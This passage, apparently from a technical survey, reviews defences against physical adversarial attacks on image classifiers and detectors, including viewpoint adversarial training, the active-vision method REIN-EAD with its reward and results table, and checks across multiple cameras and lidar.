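Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures stayed at about 77% in all three cases. More than half of the improvement came from adding rendered images with random lighting, and choosing the worst lighting added another 25 points. But every photograph showed an orange, so a classifier that labelled more images of any kind "orange" would also have scored higher. The researchers didn't optimise the projected light against the retrained classifiers, so they didn't test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

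A newer method, VIAT, trains classifiers on viewpoints they handle badly (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, 2023). For each object, it searches for several clusters of these camera positions and trains on views drawn from them. Objects of the same category can share clusters because, as *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes, a bad viewpoint for one object is often bad for another. VIAT made several classifiers significantly more reliable from unusual angles.

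These tests used unaltered objects, so VIAT should reduce the errors that classifiers make without any attack. Those errors complicate many measurements of adversarial meshes. VIAT may not help against a dent or texture optimised to fool the retrained classifier.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested printed clothes against a person detector adversarially trained on faint pixel noise. The detector missed people in only 5.5% of frames when they wore an outfit made for an undefended detector, but in 76.6% when the attacker had optimised the outfit against the trained detector itself. Training on rendered clothes might have worked better.

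### Looking again from another position

A robot or a movable camera can gather more evidence before it decides. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called REIN-EAD. One network combines the current picture with a running summary of earlier ones and gives an answer. A second network uses the updated summary to choose how far to turn the camera horizontally and vertically. This repeats for up to 16 steps in the paper's face-recognition tests.

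The second network learns by trial and error in a simulator. After each move it receives the reward

r_t = L(ŷ_{t−1}, y) − γ L(ŷ_t, y),

where L(ŷ_t, y) is the loss for the answer at step t and γ is 0.95. If a new view cuts the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the reward is 2.0 − 0.475 = 1.525. If the loss instead rises from 0.5 to 2.0, the reward is −1.4. The correct answer y is necessary only during training. An earlier version chose whichever single move promised the most information and often returned to views it had already seen. REIN-EAD learns to plan a whole sequence of moves.

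Yang, Wu and colleagues tested it on 1,192 scanned objects rendered in PyTorch3D. They call one of their attacks "MeshAdv", but it only recolours a patch on the object's surface and moves no vertices. The patch is sized at 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front, and the attack optimises its colours over the camera's full range of positions. The table shows attack success rates for this patch and for a patch adapted to each defence.

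| Defence | "MeshAdv" patch | Adapted patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 100% |
| DIFFender, which repairs images with a diffusion model | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| PatchZero, which finds and blanks out patches | 7.5% | 80.7% |
| Segment and Complete | 10.5% | 57.0% |
| Training on adversarial patches | 7.3% | 59.8% |
| REIN-EAD | 4.3% | 29.0% |

REIN-EAD did best in both columns without losing accuracy on unaltered objects. The last column doesn't always show the worst case, though, because an attacker who knew about DIFFender could reuse the first patch and succeed 61.4% of the time.

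The adapted attack on REIN-EAD was also limited because it optimised the patch over random camera movements instead of the ones REIN-EAD would make. Calculating gradients through the whole sequence takes so much memory that the researchers could do it only for four steps of the earlier version, not for 16. On those four steps, the full calculation was slightly less effective than random movements, which suggests that the approximation is reasonable, though a better-equipped attacker might still do more damage.

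In a separate test in CARLA, camouflage patches on the sides of cars lowered a detector's average precision to 38.9%, and the REIN-EAD defence raised it to 82.9%. These attacks targeted the detector, not the network that moves the camera.

It is uncertain how well REIN-EAD would work on a fully altered object. In the test with scanned objects, the camera could swing 90 degrees to either side or directly overhead, where a patch on the front is hard to see. A whole-surface texture or an altered shape would still be visible from those angles. REIN-EAD also failed when a patch covered the most distinctive part of an object. For example, a green doll with its face covered was still classified as "broccoli" from every view. All the tests used simulated cameras and patches, and the method can't help a fixed security camera.

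### Comparing views and sensors

A system with several fixed cameras could classify the object from each view and raise an alarm when the labels disagree. This should catch a shape optimised for one view, since Liu, Tao and colleagues found that such shapes fooled a classifier from only 0.6% of other views.

An attacker can respond by optimising the object over many views. When Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes over 15 views, the shapes received the target label in 48% of new views across a 60-degree range. If three cameras in that range made independent errors, all three would give the target label about 11% of the time (0.48³). For the printed turtle, which a classifier called a rifle in 82% of photographs, all three would agree on "rifle" about 55% of the time. Neighbouring views tend to produce the same error, so the cameras would probably agree more often than these estimates suggest.

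False alarms would also be a problem. In simulated tests by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier recognised unaltered objects in 68.8% of random poses. At that rate, three independent views would all be correct only about a third of the time.

Yang, Wu and colleagues tested a related face-recognition defence that combined pictures from random camera positions. It cut the success rate of a patch that wasn't optimised for changes of viewpoint from 100% to 4%. The success rate of a patch optimised over a range of angles fell only from 98% to 77%. REIN-EAD reduced the success rate of this second patch to 7%, so choosing the views and combining them well mattered much more than having several.

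Combining cameras doesn't necessarily defend against an adversarial texture either. Li, Xiang and colleagues optimised a coloured cylinder over thousands of moments, and it more than halved the precision of a driving system with six cameras. That system merges the pictures into one map without checking them against each other, so the experiment didn't test whether a consistency check would help.

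Comparing camera and lidar readings is more promising against altered textures than altered shapes, because repainting an object doesn't change the distances lidar measures. An altered shape can fool both sensors at once, leaving no disagreement to detect, as Cao, Wang and colleagues showed with a traffic cone in a driving simulator.
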